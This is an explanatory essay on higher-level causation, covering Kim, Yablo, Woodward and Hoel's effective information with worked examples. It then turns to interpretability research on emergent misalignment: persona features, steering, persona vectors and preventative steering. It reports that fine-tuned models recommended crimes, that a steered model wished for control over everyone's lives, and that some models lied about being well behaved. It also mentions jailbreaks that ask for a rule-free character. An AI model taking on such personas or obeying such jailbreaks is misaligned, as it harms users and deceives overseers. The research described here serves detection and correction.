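One worry is that the argument rules out too many causes. Transistors carry out the program's instructions, and transistors consist of smaller things, so the philosopher Ned Block asked whether all causal powers would drain away to the lowest level of physics, if there is one. Kim answered that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does. This accounts for the table's weight, but it helps less with an instruction such as ADD, which different chips carry out with different circuits. If such instructions have no causal powers of their own, a programmer who blames a crash on a line of code makes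 the same mistake as the opponent who blamed the defeat on the habit.

### Identifying the trait with its components

Kim's own solution, functional reduction, is to deny that the trait is distinct from the component states. We first define a property by what it does, then find what does that in a particular system and explain how. This works for traits because a disposition is already defined by the behaviour it leads to. On Kim's view, the habit in the version of CHESS that considers its lowest-rated pieces first is just the search order and the scoring routine working together, so it has the same effects they do. On this account, the opponent's remark refers to a real cause but doesn't explain how it works.

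A drawback of this view is that the habit is a different thing in another version, where a rule about the highest-rated piece produces it. If all four versions lose, their defeats have four different causes, and "it brings its queen out early" is a convenient label for all of them. An opponent who has beaten all four with the same plan may find this hard to accept.

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau (2002) also denies that a whole competes with its parts. His subject is downward causation, in which a whole affects smaller things, including its own parts. One of his examples is a glider gun in the Game of Life that sends out a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path comes alive when a glider touches it, stays alive for three more steps, and is then dead for 42, until the next glider arrives. The gun is a large-scale cause, and the cell's repeating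 pattern is a small-scale effect.

Some philosophers find this circular, because the gun depends on cells and yet is supposed to influence them. Bedau replies that the gun can't alter the cells it consists of at this moment, but it can affect what cells do later. It doesn't break the birth and death rule either, because it works through that rule. As for exclusion, he says that the gun's effect is just the combined effect of its cells, repeated step after step, so there is no second cause for the cells to exclude. He compares the gun to a wave that dislodges a grain of sand by demolishing a sand castle, where the wave and the water in it aren't competing causes.

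Bedau argues that mentioning the gun can add to an explanation even if the gun's effect is only the combined effect of its cells. He contrasts the gun with a disorderly mass of cells that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. Only the history of the individual cells explains that stream. A gun's stream has a further explanation, because the gun would have produced the same stream even if something had destroyed its first six gliders, and so would other guns made of different cells. Similarly, if a transit strike causes a traffic jam that makes everyone in an office late, they would still have been late with different cars on the road.

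Bedau thinks the large-scale explanation in cases like the gun and the traffic jam reflects a structure in the world and doesn't merely spare us tedious calculation. He accepts that without such a structure, the large-scale causation would be spurious. A chess program that habitually brings its queen out resembles the gun, since it would probably have done so even if its opponent had opened differently, while a program that does it once because of a freak position resembles the accidental stream.

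This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on particular parts, but weaker evidence that the pattern contributes anything in a single case. Kim could accept every fact Bedau gives about the gun. They agree that the components produce the whole effect in each case, but disagree about whether something that many different arrangements share can itself be a cause.

### Causes at the right level of detail

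The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave a reason to think that a trait can be a cause. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo says that the cause was the triangle's being red, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what mattered and leaving out what didn't. He rejects the premise about double causes, at least for cases like this. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not like two bullets. He thinks that physical states are related to mental states in much the same way as scarlet is to red.

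The complete contents of the chess program's memory on move four were enough to cause its defeat, but they include the time on the clock display, which made no difference. The description "it brought its queen out early" leaves out the time but may still fail the test. If the opponent would have won anyway, the early queen wasn't the cause, and if CHESS loses whenever any valuable piece comes out early, "queen" is too specific. One objection to Yablo is that the four versions of CHESS may have nothing in common inside, whereas shades of red resemble each other in colour. If so, it is less clear that each set of components is just a way of having the same property.

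James Woodward's interventionism gives a more practical test, on which X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Suppose a programmer has CHESS play 100 games against other deterministic programs, and it loses 70. She then changes CHESS so that it doesn't move its queen before move ten, and replays the games against the same opponents from the same starting conditions. CHESS now loses 40. At most 40 of the original 70 defeats would have happened anyway, so at least 30 depended on the early queen moves, and she can compare the games one by one to find out which.

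Changing one number in the scoring routine might also have prevented some of those defeats, in which case that number is also a cause. These claims are compatible, because both statements about what would have changed the result can be true. Woodward therefore also rejects the inference that if the components are enough, nothing else is a cause.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that on Woodward's original definition, nobody can intervene on such a trait. An intervention on the habit is supposed to affect the result only through the habit, but the programmer can't change the habit without changing components that also affect the result in other ways. Woodward responded by revising the definition so that an experimenter doesn't have to hold constant the components that determine the trait. This is reasonable, since nobody could hold them constant while changing the trait. A defender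 of the exclusion argument can still object that the revision already assumes the trait could be a cause.

The objection does point to a practical difficulty, since a change to the program may have side effects. If the programmer makes the scoring routine accept weaker opening moves, the queen stays at home, but the pawns and knights also move differently, and that could be why the program loses less often. She should therefore try several ways of keeping the queen back. If they all reduce the defeats by about the same amount, bringing the queen out early is probably a cause of the defeats. Researchers face the same difficulty when they intervene on neural networks.

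### Effective information

These replies try to show that a large-scale cause can exist alongside its components. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a bolder claim, that a large-scale description can be more informative about causes than a complete description of the parts. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives, on average, about the next one:

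EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂[p(j|i) / q(j)]

Here p(j|i) is the probability that state j follows when the experimenter sets state i, and q(j) is the average of p(j|i) over all states i. A switch that reliably turns a bulb on or off has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 settings, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

For example, suppose a program has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads back to itself. If the experimenter puts the program in each state a quarter of the time, the next state is state 1 three-quarters of the time and state 4 the rest, so q(1) = 3/4 and q(4) = 1/4. States 1, 2 and 3 each contribute log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and state 4 contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

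If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The experimenter sets A half the time and B half the time, so each contributes log₂ 2, and the effective information is 1 bit. The less detailed description scores higher, which Hoel calls causal emergence. He compares it to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct signals so that each gets through reliably. In his own four-state example, the first three states lead to one another at random, but the scores are the same. He also reports a gain, from 2.43 to 3 bits, in a deterministic network of six AND gates.

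In a reversible program, each state leads to a different next state, so anyone who knows the present state can work out the previous one. Suppose 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Every next state is then equally common, so each state contributes log₂ 4, and the effective information is 2 bits. Grouping the states can only lower this, because three groups give at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and two groups at most 1 bit. The same reasoning applies to any number of states. Hoel accepts this limit but leaves open whether physical systems are reversible at their lowest level. Ordinary software isn't reversible, because when a program overwrites a stored value, several earlier states can lead to the same later one.

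### Whether the gain is real

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the gain a "normalization issue". The two calculations describe different experiments. In the first, the experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time. In the second, she sets it half the time, under the name B. If she uses the same interventions for both descriptions, the scores are equal:

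| How she divides the interventions | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Equally between the two groups | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, she sets each of states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time. Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Aaronson points out that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, so a description of the groups can't help with prediction more than the exact state does.

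Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make the different criticism that Hoel's measure sometimes groups states with quite different effects. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 is harmless because they have exactly the same effect, but when the effects differ, the result of an intervention on the group depends on which member the experimenter sets. Eberhardt and Lee give the example of total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, raising the total has no definite effect until someone specifies the mixture. Hoel specifies the mixture of states by giving every member of a group equal weight, which they consider arbitrary. "Keep the queen at home" is ambiguous in the same way, since the result depends on what CHESS plays instead.

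They also show that the best grouping can depend on how often someone looks at the system. In one example with three states, Hoel's method merges two of them when applied to one step at a time but keeps all three separate when applied to two steps together. If the groups were part of the system's causal structure, they should not depend on the choice of time step.

Hoel's early reply was that nature may itself intervene on a system in a pattern that matches the large-scale description. This is possible, but it would have to be shown for each system. He has also defended equal interventions at every scale. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) give the example of a light switch, which people test by comparing "up" with "down" without weighting the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms each allows, and they liken this to a randomised trial. This is a sensible way to design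 an experiment at one scale, but it doesn't follow that the scores from two differently designed experiments measure the amount of causation at each scale. Aaronson kept his view after reading a five-page response from Hoel.

### The 2025 versions

Hoel has since changed the theory. Hoel's newsletter post *Now published* acknowledges that the original mathematics did not convince everyone. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) accepts that the old theory could find emergence only with equal interventions at each scale, and that a theory of emergence should not depend on this. The new theory is based on how far causes are sufficient and necessary for their effects. Its information-theoretic score amounts to effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ n. The four-state program scores 0.81/2, or 0.41, and the two groups score 1/1, or 1.

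Hoel still recommends equal interventions at each scale, but says the gain can occur without them. This happens in the small program, where the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 if the experimenter sets the four original states equally often and uses the same interventions for both descriptions.

That answers the objection that the gain always comes from changing the interventions. But both descriptions now contain the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises only because the maximum has fallen from 2 bits to 1. The grouped description uses a larger share of its capacity without containing any information that the detailed one lacks.

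Hoel would say that the point is whether a cause is necessary for its effect, not how much it helps to predict it. In his example of a thermostat that reads 20°C, the exact arrangement of the air particles is enough to predict the reading but isn't necessary for it, because many other arrangements would have given the same reading. The temperature of the room is necessary. In the small program, group A is necessary for the outcome, but state 1 isn't, since states 2 and 3 also lead to it. Hoel's score is close to a numerical version of Yablo's idea of proportionality, so someone who already thinks that causes should be proportional has a reason to accept it as a measure of causation. A defender of the exclusion argument can reply that it measures how well a description fits, not causation.

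The new theory also gives a milder answer to the exclusion argument, because it allows several scales to contribute. In the old theory, the scale with the highest score could exclude the components, a result Hoel now calls counterintuitive. Jansma and Hoel look for each scale's contribution by comparing every possible grouping of a system's states with the finer groupings beneath it. In a system with one starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 possible groupings added anything, and the one that divided the states into start, cycle and end added the most.

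The number of groupings grows extremely fast with the number of states, reaching 4,140 for eight states. Jansma and Hoel analysed networks of 40 states by sampling the groupings. A program with only 32 bits of memory has more than four billion states, so the method is far from being able to test a real chess program, let alone a language model.

Even with unlimited computing power, the score would be a doubtful test of whether a habit causes defeats. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible by keeping a record of what it would otherwise erase. A reversible version of CHESS could play the same moves as the original. If its complete state included the opponent's moves, that version would have the maximum score, and on Hoel's theory no larger-scale description could improve on it. But the program would still bring its queen out just as early, and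 keeping the queen at home would still prevent the same defeats.

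## Finding the causes of a trait inside a trained model

Nobody assigned a function to each weight of a trained model, as programmers do for each part of a chess program, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A researcher can therefore list every weight and activation without learning which of them a trait depends on. She has to look for a larger variable, such as a pattern across many units, and show that the trait depends on it.

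Researchers propose a variable inside the model as the cause of a behaviour, predict how the behaviour will change if they alter the variable, and then alter it to test the prediction. Observing the variable isn't enough, because it may only correlate with the behaviour, as the activity of some of the Atari's transistors did with the brightness of the screen.

### Swapping activations between two runs

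Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". In their account, the model combines the two names at "Jordan", retrieves the player's sport there, and passes it on to the last word. A researcher could test this with a second prompt, "Serena Williams plays":

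1. She runs the model on the Jordan prompt and records its activations.
2. She runs it on the Williams prompt, but at one layer she replaces the activations at "Williams" with those she recorded at "Jordan".
3. She checks whether "basketball" has become more likely than "tennis".

If the answer has changed, the activations at that place carry information that affects it. By repeating the swap at other layers and other words, she can find where the information is at each stage. But the swap copies everything at that place, perhaps including the player's nationality and first name, so it doesn't show which part of the information the model used.

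Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and checks whether the network goes through the same steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The network has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and the researcher thinks h₁ holds S.

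1. She runs the algorithm on 4, 5 and 6, and notes that S is 9.
2. She runs the algorithm on 1, 2 and 3, but sets S to 9. The answer is now 9 + 3 = 12, where it would have been 6.
3. She makes the same swap in the network, running it on 1, 2 and 3 with h₁ set to the value it had for 4, 5 and 6.
4. She checks whether the network's answer is also 12.

If h₁ is a + b and h₂ is c, the answer after the swap is 12. Another network might have h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c. It also adds correctly, but its answer after the swap is 4 + 5 = 9, so it doesn't compute the sum in the proposed way. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and reports the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

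A variable can also be spread over several units. If h₁ = a + b + c, h₂ = a + b − c and the output is h₁, then S is the average of the two units, and neither unit holds it alone. Replacing the average with 9 without changing the difference between the units again gives 12. A combination of units like this is a direction in activation space. Geiger and colleagues later developed a method that searches for such directions automatically.

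### The toxic persona feature

Both methods need a candidate variable to test. When a model trained on insecure code began to recommend crimes, nobody knew in advance which variable that would be. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into simpler pieces. If x is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

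x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where b is constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each aᵢ is the strength of that direction at this token. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, gave the autoencoder 2.1 million directions but let it use only 64 at any one token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, over about 136 billion tokens of text, to make the sum match x as closely as possible. With so few directions available at a time, many of them come to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

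Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with versions of it that they had fine-tuned on insecure code or on obviously bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance:

1. They gave 44 test prompts to each model and calculated how much the average strength of every feature had risen after fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They added each of these directions to the original GPT-4o's activations, which is called steering, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. They tried these at different strengths, rejecting any that made more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and ended up with ten.
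4. They read the texts in which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represented.

The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". It also responded to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. If we pick one such prompt and one ordinary request at random, the feature's peak activity is higher for the jailbreak 96% of the time. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

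Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked for one wish, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature's direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Among the models trained on the synthetic advice and code, the feature's activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

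The feature also gave early warning of misaligned behaviour. In models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, it rose substantially at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is stronger evidence than the feature's match with models already known to be misaligned, because the feature rose in mixtures where the behavioural test had missed the danger.

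The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all the misconduct. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which steering with a sarcasm feature did increase. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misconduct. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, and some of those models gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose. Those models had also become incoherent, so their bad answers probably had another cause.

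### Steering in four other models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues published *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which repeats the search in four models whose weights are public. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies let them exclude features that became more active only because the model was trained on text about that field. They then read descriptions of the remaining features, chose about 30 promising ones in each model, and steered the model with each one.

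The table gives the highest share of misaligned answers, counting only steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best result from steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
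| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The last column shows each model's highest result across the three fields. In their summary, Vetter and colleagues give lower figures for Llama and Qwen (22.92% and 24.58%), which don't match their results by field. By the higher figures, steering with one feature had a larger effect than fine-tuning in the two Gemma models and a smaller effect in the other two.

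Each rate comes from 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions. The rates in the steering column are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from many features and strengths and so is partly due to luck. But luck can't explain the whole effect. When the researchers steered with 50 random features from the same group of strongly shifted ones, the best rate for each feature averaged 0.06% in both Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The features chosen by meaning averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen.

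Subtracting a feature from the misaligned models sometimes worked just as well. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, which the researchers associate with megalomaniac declarations, cut the rate of misalignment to about 1% in all three fields. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not remove it across the fields. A feature's ability to produce a trait is therefore a poor guide to whether the trait depends on that feature in a model that already has the trait.

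### From features to documents

If fine-tuning strengthens a feature that the model already had, the feature must have come from earlier training. Vetter and colleagues looked for the likely source of such features in one million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics. They ran the models on these documents and ranked the documents by the average strength of each of 23 features that could cause misalignment.

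The top-ranked documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, role-play about domination, and accounts of abuse. Others shared no topic but had a common tone of mockery or cynicism. This supports the suspicion that the original training text contained plenty of material for broad misconduct, even though the fine-tuning did not target it.

The evidence is indirect. The developers haven't published the data they trained these models on, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar public collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it, just as a new detective novel can remind a reader of Sherlock Holmes. Testing whether such documents create the feature would require training models with and without them, which they could not afford to do.

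Researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the documents causes misalignment. For features from three of the models, they selected 1,000 highly ranked documents and had a language model write a prompt for each. In one version, another model cleaned up the web page but kept its content and tone, and the result became the assistant's answer. In the other, the model used the page only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer.

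The human-written documents did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, where 32.08% of answers were incoherent. With the newly written pairs, Gemma 3 reached 10.42%, and 9.58% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also worked on the other, so their effect wasn't specific to one network.

Pairs that a model wrote from random web pages had a smaller effect, 3.96% in Gemma 3 with the same training settings. The subject matter therefore contributes to the effect, but it isn't enough without a suitable form. It is unclear whether the human-written text failed to cause misalignment because web pages make poor answers to questions, or because models learn more easily from another model's text. To test this, people could write direct answers on the same themes. If those also caused misalignment, authorship would not be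 the reason.

### Persona directions as gates

Beckmann and Butlin suggest why strengthening one feature would change answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests all at once. On their hypothesis, the model's weights already contain many ways of getting from a question to an answer, including malicious ones, and a persona direction works as a gate, with the position along it determining which of them are in use. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code could hardly teach a model how to be malicious about dinner guests, but it could open the gate to malicious behaviour the model had already learned.

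Fine-tuning can open such a gate through small weight changes that replace h with h + αv for every input, where h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the persona direction and α is a fixed number. This is the same operation as steering. It may be the easiest change for the optimiser to find. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which shifting the persona direction reduced the loss more efficiently than learning only the narrow behaviour.

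They also point out that steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the gate has to open before the model settles on an answer. But steering any variable that later layers need to process would produce the same pattern, so this shows that the direction matters early but doesn't show that it is a gate.

Gilg and colleagues provide better evidence. They found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. This direction is weakly active when the ordinary assistant is asked to write a phishing email, but strongly active when the model has an evil persona. The persona therefore seems to change how the model evaluates tasks internally as well as how it words its answers.

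In one experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited a persona partway through a conversation. They started from a transcript in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. A language model writes each new word using stored results from processing earlier words. The researchers shifted the stored results for only the model's own earlier turns, by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters. They left the transcript unchanged.

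The researchers then asked both models "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully like the assistant) to 9 (fully like the other character). The researchers call the result preliminary, but it suggests that a persona can persist through a conversation partly in activations the user never sees, as well as in the visible text.

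### What an answer implies about the speaker

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each example in this later training is evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict an example's effect, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question.

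We can illustrate this with a simplified calculation using Bayes' rule and invented figures. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a careful one to supply insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it. After one such example, the odds are 99 to 50, so the probability of malice is about 34%. After a second, independent example, the odds are 99 to 2,500 and the probability is about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have been about equally likely to provide it, and the odds would have stayed at about 99 to 1.

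This explains why Betley and colleagues' model stayed well behaved when the users in its training examples asked for the same insecure code. But under the simplified version, the model trained on 6,000 unrequested examples should have been malicious nearly all the time, and it answered most questions normally. Marks and colleagues allow for more than two characters, and many examples of insecure code would also fit a careless programmer. Including more characters makes their account more realistic but its predictions less definite.

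Their account also covers training without any examples of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no German answers from Pangolin. A gate alone gives no reason to expect this, but it makes sense if the model treats the statement as information about a character.

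The two accounts are compatible, and they differ in much the same way as Marr's levels. Persona selection is about why certain examples would favour a certain character, while the gateway hypothesis is about how a network could switch between characters. Either could be true without the other. A model might select characters through thousands of small changes with no single gate, or a gate might control something other than a character, such as a sarcastic tone.

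Neither account predicted all the later results. Vetter and colleagues presented the human-written documents as the assistant's own answers, so persona selection would seem to predict at least some coherent misalignment from villainous text. Defenders could reply that a fan page about a villain is little evidence that its writer is one. Some models in Weckauff and colleagues' study gave harmful answers but described themselves as well behaved, which is another difficulty for persona selection. A malicious character might lie about itself, but if persona selection can explain both honest and lying villains, its defenders need to specify in advance which will appear.

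Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They discuss a Claude model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then contradicted itself, which no plausible character would do. They suggest that the model was portraying a character badly. This may be right, but if every odd answer can be explained this way, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

### Many explanations of a tiny network

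Even a successful intervention can leave several explanations possible. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

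The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could perform the task with the rest removed. They found 85, and each could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways. They then started from two algorithms and looked for units that matched each algorithm's steps under the swapping test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

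As the number of units in each hidden layer grew from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four functions.

These counts overstate the disagreement a little, because two explanations count as different even if they propose the same algorithm in slightly different places. XOR also has only four possible input pairs, which gives experimenters few ways to tell algorithms apart. A language model handles far more inputs but also has far more parts, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show that it does. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

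One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two explanations both predict what the network will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. Anyone who wants to know how the network really works needs stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out, and combining several kinds of evidence. Although many explanations can pass the swapping test, it does rule some out, as the second adding network showed.

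Persona features raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues narrowed thousands of shifted features down to ten, but a different selection method gives a different list. In a later post, OpenAI selected features by estimating how much each contributed to the misaligned answers, and again found many that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, with labels such as "hacker", "satan" and "immoral". These features may be parts of one character, overlapping descriptions of the same activity, or separate causes, and steering with one at a time can't show which.

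### Whether the model normally uses the feature

Steering can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. If the adding network had a third unit that feeds into the output but stays at 0 for every ordinary input, setting that unit to 6 would turn an answer of 6 into 12. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions on language models might activate such dormant mechanisms. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation would still let people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for someone who wants control, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred in the first place.

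The toxic persona feature isn't dormant in this way, since its activation rises during fine-tuning and subtracting it reduces the misconduct. But subtracting a fixed amount at every token may push the model well past its original state, towards an especially harmless character. Resetting the feature to exactly its value in the original model, while changing nothing else, would be more informative. This is activation patching between two models.

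Strengthening a feature can suppress a trait even if weakening that feature did not cause the trait. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad examples weakens some features, and that strengthening certain of them made the misaligned models behave well again. But weakening them in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Vetter and colleagues similarly strengthened a feature associated with the assistant's role, which reduced misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67% in the Llama model trained on medical advice.

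Wang and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the feature without already knowing what misconduct to look for. They ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples, without the prompts that bring out misaligned answers. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so a researcher reading through the top hundred would have seen all four. She would still have needed to guess which of the hundred mattered and think of a test.

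### Activity that the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, and whatever the 64 features at a token don't capture remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues examined one layer of GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues tried up to three layers in each model, and most of the features that shifted strongly had no obvious connection with good or bad conduct. Marks and colleagues suggest that features surviving from the original training may be easier to interpret than those that later training creates. If so, researchers will keep finding familiar characters partly because those are easier to recognise.

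An explanation can leave out most of a system and still be right about one trait. Floyd and Jacobson left out most of the software that routers run, but they showed that the timer rule was enough to make routers synchronise. Nobody has yet shown the equivalent for persona features. One way to try would be to replace a misaligned model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and ask the model the same questions. If the misconduct remained, the features would contain enough to produce it; if it disappeared, part of the cause would lie in the activity that the autoencoder leaves out.

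## Predicting and changing traits

Developers can predict or change a trait without fully explaining it. A direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens the trait may be enough. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature by searching 2.1 million candidates. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a shorter method that starts with a named trait, such as sycophancy, and finds a single direction for it, called a persona vector.

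### Computing a persona vector

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares ways of giving a model 50 different behaviours, follows essentially this recipe:

1. Ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite.
2. Record the activations at one layer for both sets of answers.
3. Average each set and subtract the second average from the first.

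The persona vector is v = m₁ − m₂, where m₁ is the model's average activation when its answers show the trait and m₂ is the average when they don't. To steer the model, a developer replaces its activations h with h + αv while it answers. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The developer can also measure how strongly an answer shows the trait by projecting its activations onto v, which gives (h · v)/|v|, where |v| is the length of v.

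Suppose the layer had only two units. Two answers that show the trait have activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), which average (4, 5). Two answers that don't show it have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. A new answer with activations (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. This is closer to the average projection without the trait, 1.4, than to the average with it, 6.4. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the activations to (3.5, 3) and the projection to 4.5.

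The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their topics, but not other features that usually accompany the trait. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, v partly represents length, and steering against flattery will also shorten the answers. *VSPO* (2026) notes that steering may affect several attributes at once, and that its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how the researcher built the vector.

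### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

A developer can also use the vector before fine-tuning to predict how the trait will change. She runs the original model over the training answers and compares their average projection onto the vector with that of the model's own answers to the same questions. In the two-unit example, training answers that averaged (3, 3) would have a projection of 4.2, compared with 1.4 for the model's own answers, so she would expect the trait to grow stronger. Chen and colleagues found that shifts along a persona direction can predict changes in behaviour, as Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* This method, like extending a scaling curve, works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

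Mukherjee and colleagues forecast something different, namely how far a trait will spread beyond the subject of the training examples. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often the trait appeared in answers on the training subject (p₁) and on another subject (p₂). Across many training settings, the two rates roughly fitted

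Φ⁻¹(p₂) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p₁),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take a = −1 and b = 0.8, which are invented values. If half of the medical answers are unsafe, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the formula predicts Φ(−1), or 16%, on the other subject. If 84% are unsafe, it predicts about 42%.

For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When the researchers predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the median R² (the share of variation the prediction explains) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as one model whose slope for medical questions after training on sports advice was 0.16, while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

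Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so a developer adjusting these settings could limit the spread only by teaching the trait less well. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects. In one model trained on medical advice and tested on sports, the slope was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 when all layers were trained, and 0.69 when only the last three were. Sycophancy spread about equally whichever layers were trained. The method is useful to a developer who has already fine-tuned a model and tested it on one subject, but she can't use it to predict from the data alone what the model will learn.

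### Steering during training

Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model weakens the trait only while the developer keeps subtracting it. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Fine-tuning can give a model a trait by shifting its activations in a fixed direction. If the developer supplies that shift, the weights don't have to learn it, and it disappears when she removes the vector.

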